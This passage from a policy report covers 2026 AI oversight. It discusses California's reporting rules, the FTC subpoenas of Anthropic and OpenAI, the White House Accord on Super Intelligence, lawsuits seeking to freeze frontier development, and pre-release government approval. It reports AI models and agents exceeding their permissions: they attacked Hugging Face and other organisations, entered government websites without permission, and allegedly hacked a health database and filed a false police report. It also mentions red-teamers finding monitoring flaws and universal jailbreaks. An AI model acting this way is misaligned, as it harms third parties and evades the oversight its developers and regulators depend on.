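A company can report only the faults it knows about, so some would stay hidden from the regulator too. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have reported beforehand. A regulator that can test systems itself, or send in someone who can, will learn more than one that only receives documents.

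Summaries may also arrive too late. By default, California requires one every three months, but Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for only six weeks before the company announced it, so a summary could arrive after the period of secret use had ended. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

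### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has no law specific to frontier models and is using its general power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

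The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

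Investigators can compare what a company told customers in its marketing materials with what its staff knew. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC could demand any record OpenAI kept of those warnings. A rejected objection may therefore become evidence against the managers who rejected it, so they have a reason to take the next one seriously. Unfortunately, they also have a reason to discourage staff from putting objections in writing.

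The legal basis does not fit the incidents themselves well. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, not a customer misled by an advertisement, so the agency would have to connect the attack to consumer harm. That connection is easier to make if a company advertised its models as safe while privately recording serious failures.

So far the inquiry has produced demands for evidence, but no public finding, penalty or order. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Instead, it seeks an order or a settlement, and can ask for penalties if the company later violates it. Past privacy settlements have required companies to undergo independent assessments for 20 years. A similar order could require an AI developer to accept outside evaluation,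 which neither METR nor Apollo can do.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The agreement asks each company to accept four levels of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Evaluators and companies have mostly disagreed about what evaluators may see or publish, and the agreement, at one page, has little room to settle this.

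The Super Intelligence Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). A government therefore cannot sue a company simply for ignoring it, even though President Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC might have a case against a company that advertised its compliance and then shut evaluators out, because that could mislead customers. But the promise is so loose that it is difficult to prove a company broke it.

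The accord's effect is hard to isolate because Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised earlier that month to admit evaluators. Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

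In October the administration became stricter about incidents. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body co-chaired by the head of the FTC, announced that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix the problem. It was responding to what Curi's article on the subpoenas called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The penalty for failing to report an incident is unclear.

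| Rule | Before or at release | After release | Internal deployment | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | Follow the framework; report critical incidents | The framework must cover it; send regular summaries to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially as in California | Substantially as in California | Substantially as in California | The attorney general can sue from 1 January 2027 |
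| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Disputed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| FTC's general powers | No approval needed | No unfair or deceptive practices | Only if the conduct harms or misleads consumers | Usually an order, then penalties for breaking it |
| White House Accord | Outside evaluators and board oversight, with no set stage | The same | The same | No legal penalty |

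### Lawsuits that would stop development

A court can order a company to stop an activity even if no regulator has acted, if someone with the right to sue persuades a judge. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. Eight states sued OpenAI separately in October.

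Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI also had reason enough to pause because it had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

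On 12 November four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, seeking a much broader order that would freeze development of the most advanced models. The groups, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund, rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court can usually treat a business practice that breaks another law as a breach of this one too, and order the business to stop.

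The groups object to five practices:

1. Building AI that repeatedly improves itself.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
4. Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call this conduct a *public nuisance*, an old legal term for an activity that unreasonably interferes with a community's health or safety.

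The hacking claim has the firmest basis, since breaking into computers is already illegal. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists alleged incidents involving an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, among others. But hacking laws generally require intent, and the companies can answer that nobody told the models to break in. It is harder to identify an existing law against developing superintelligence. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future.

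Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they do not show that any particular model is unsafe. If judges treat them as admissions, executives and their staff may speak less frankly in public.

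Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant by 13 November. The groups could obtain internal documents even without winning a freeze, if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed.

A separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers can therefore be sued both for continuing and for slowing down together. This supports Amodei's claim that companies need the government's help to coordinate, whatever his reasons for wanting it.

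### Should a government approve models before release?

Under *binding review*, a company could not release a frontier model until a public authority had examined and approved it. The main argument is that the people who now make the decision profit from the launch. A common requirement would also mean that a company did not lose ground to rivals by being cautious, since they would have to wait too. And some releases cannot be undone. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but nobody can recall every copy of weights that have been published.

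Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, companies in the United States can already choose to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). Making this testing compulsory would be a smaller step than building a new system, but it would face several serious objections.

Few governments employ enough people who understand frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes a related criticism of a blueprint for a federal framework, arguing that its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. But there is some evidence that governments can build the expertise. Charnock and colleagues report that British and American government testers found several ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's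 safeguards, including "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Testing safeguards is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so a reviewer would still need more staff and wider access.

Delay does harm, particularly if a model can help defenders repair software or researchers develop drugs. A 30-day deadline for review would limit that harm, and would not be extreme by the companies' own standards, since METR had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. The deadline would have to come with a rule for what happens if the reviewers run out of time. If approval is automatic, a short-staffed agency will let dangerous models through, but otherwise the agency can block a model by failing to answer.

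Large companies could also gain enough influence over the regulator to make it serve their interests. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they often supply the experts who write the rules, as they did for the EU's code. Exempting small developers would protect competition, but a small developer can also build a dangerous model, for example by training it on a stronger model's outputs. An exemption based on a model's tested abilities would work better than one based on the developer's revenue, but someone would have to test the models first.

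The events of 2026 make political misuse a practical concern. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company was presenting its shares to investors. Curi wrote that this appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate government scrutiny. The agency had legitimate grounds, since Anthropic's models had attacked three organisations, and it also subpoenaed OpenAI. But an official who could veto a launch would have far more power over a disfavoured company than one who can only demand documents. Published criteria, written reasons and a fast appeal to a court would limit the abuse but not eliminate it, because even a successful appeal takes time.

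Finally, a rule can become outdated before it takes effect. OpenAI had no published standard for Critical safeguards when Astra reached the Critical threshold, and a legislature would probably take longer than a company to write one. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting out in law who decides and what the company must prove, while letting the reviewing agency update the tests.

Lawmakers would also have to choose when the review happens. A check at release would have missed the models that attacked Hugging Face, and might encourage companies to keep their strongest models internal. A review before extensive internal use would address this, though it would reach further into a company's private research and require more inspectors. California already makes large developers assess their safeguards at that stage. Lawmakers could start by letting a regulator read the assessment, including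 any staff objections, before that use begins.
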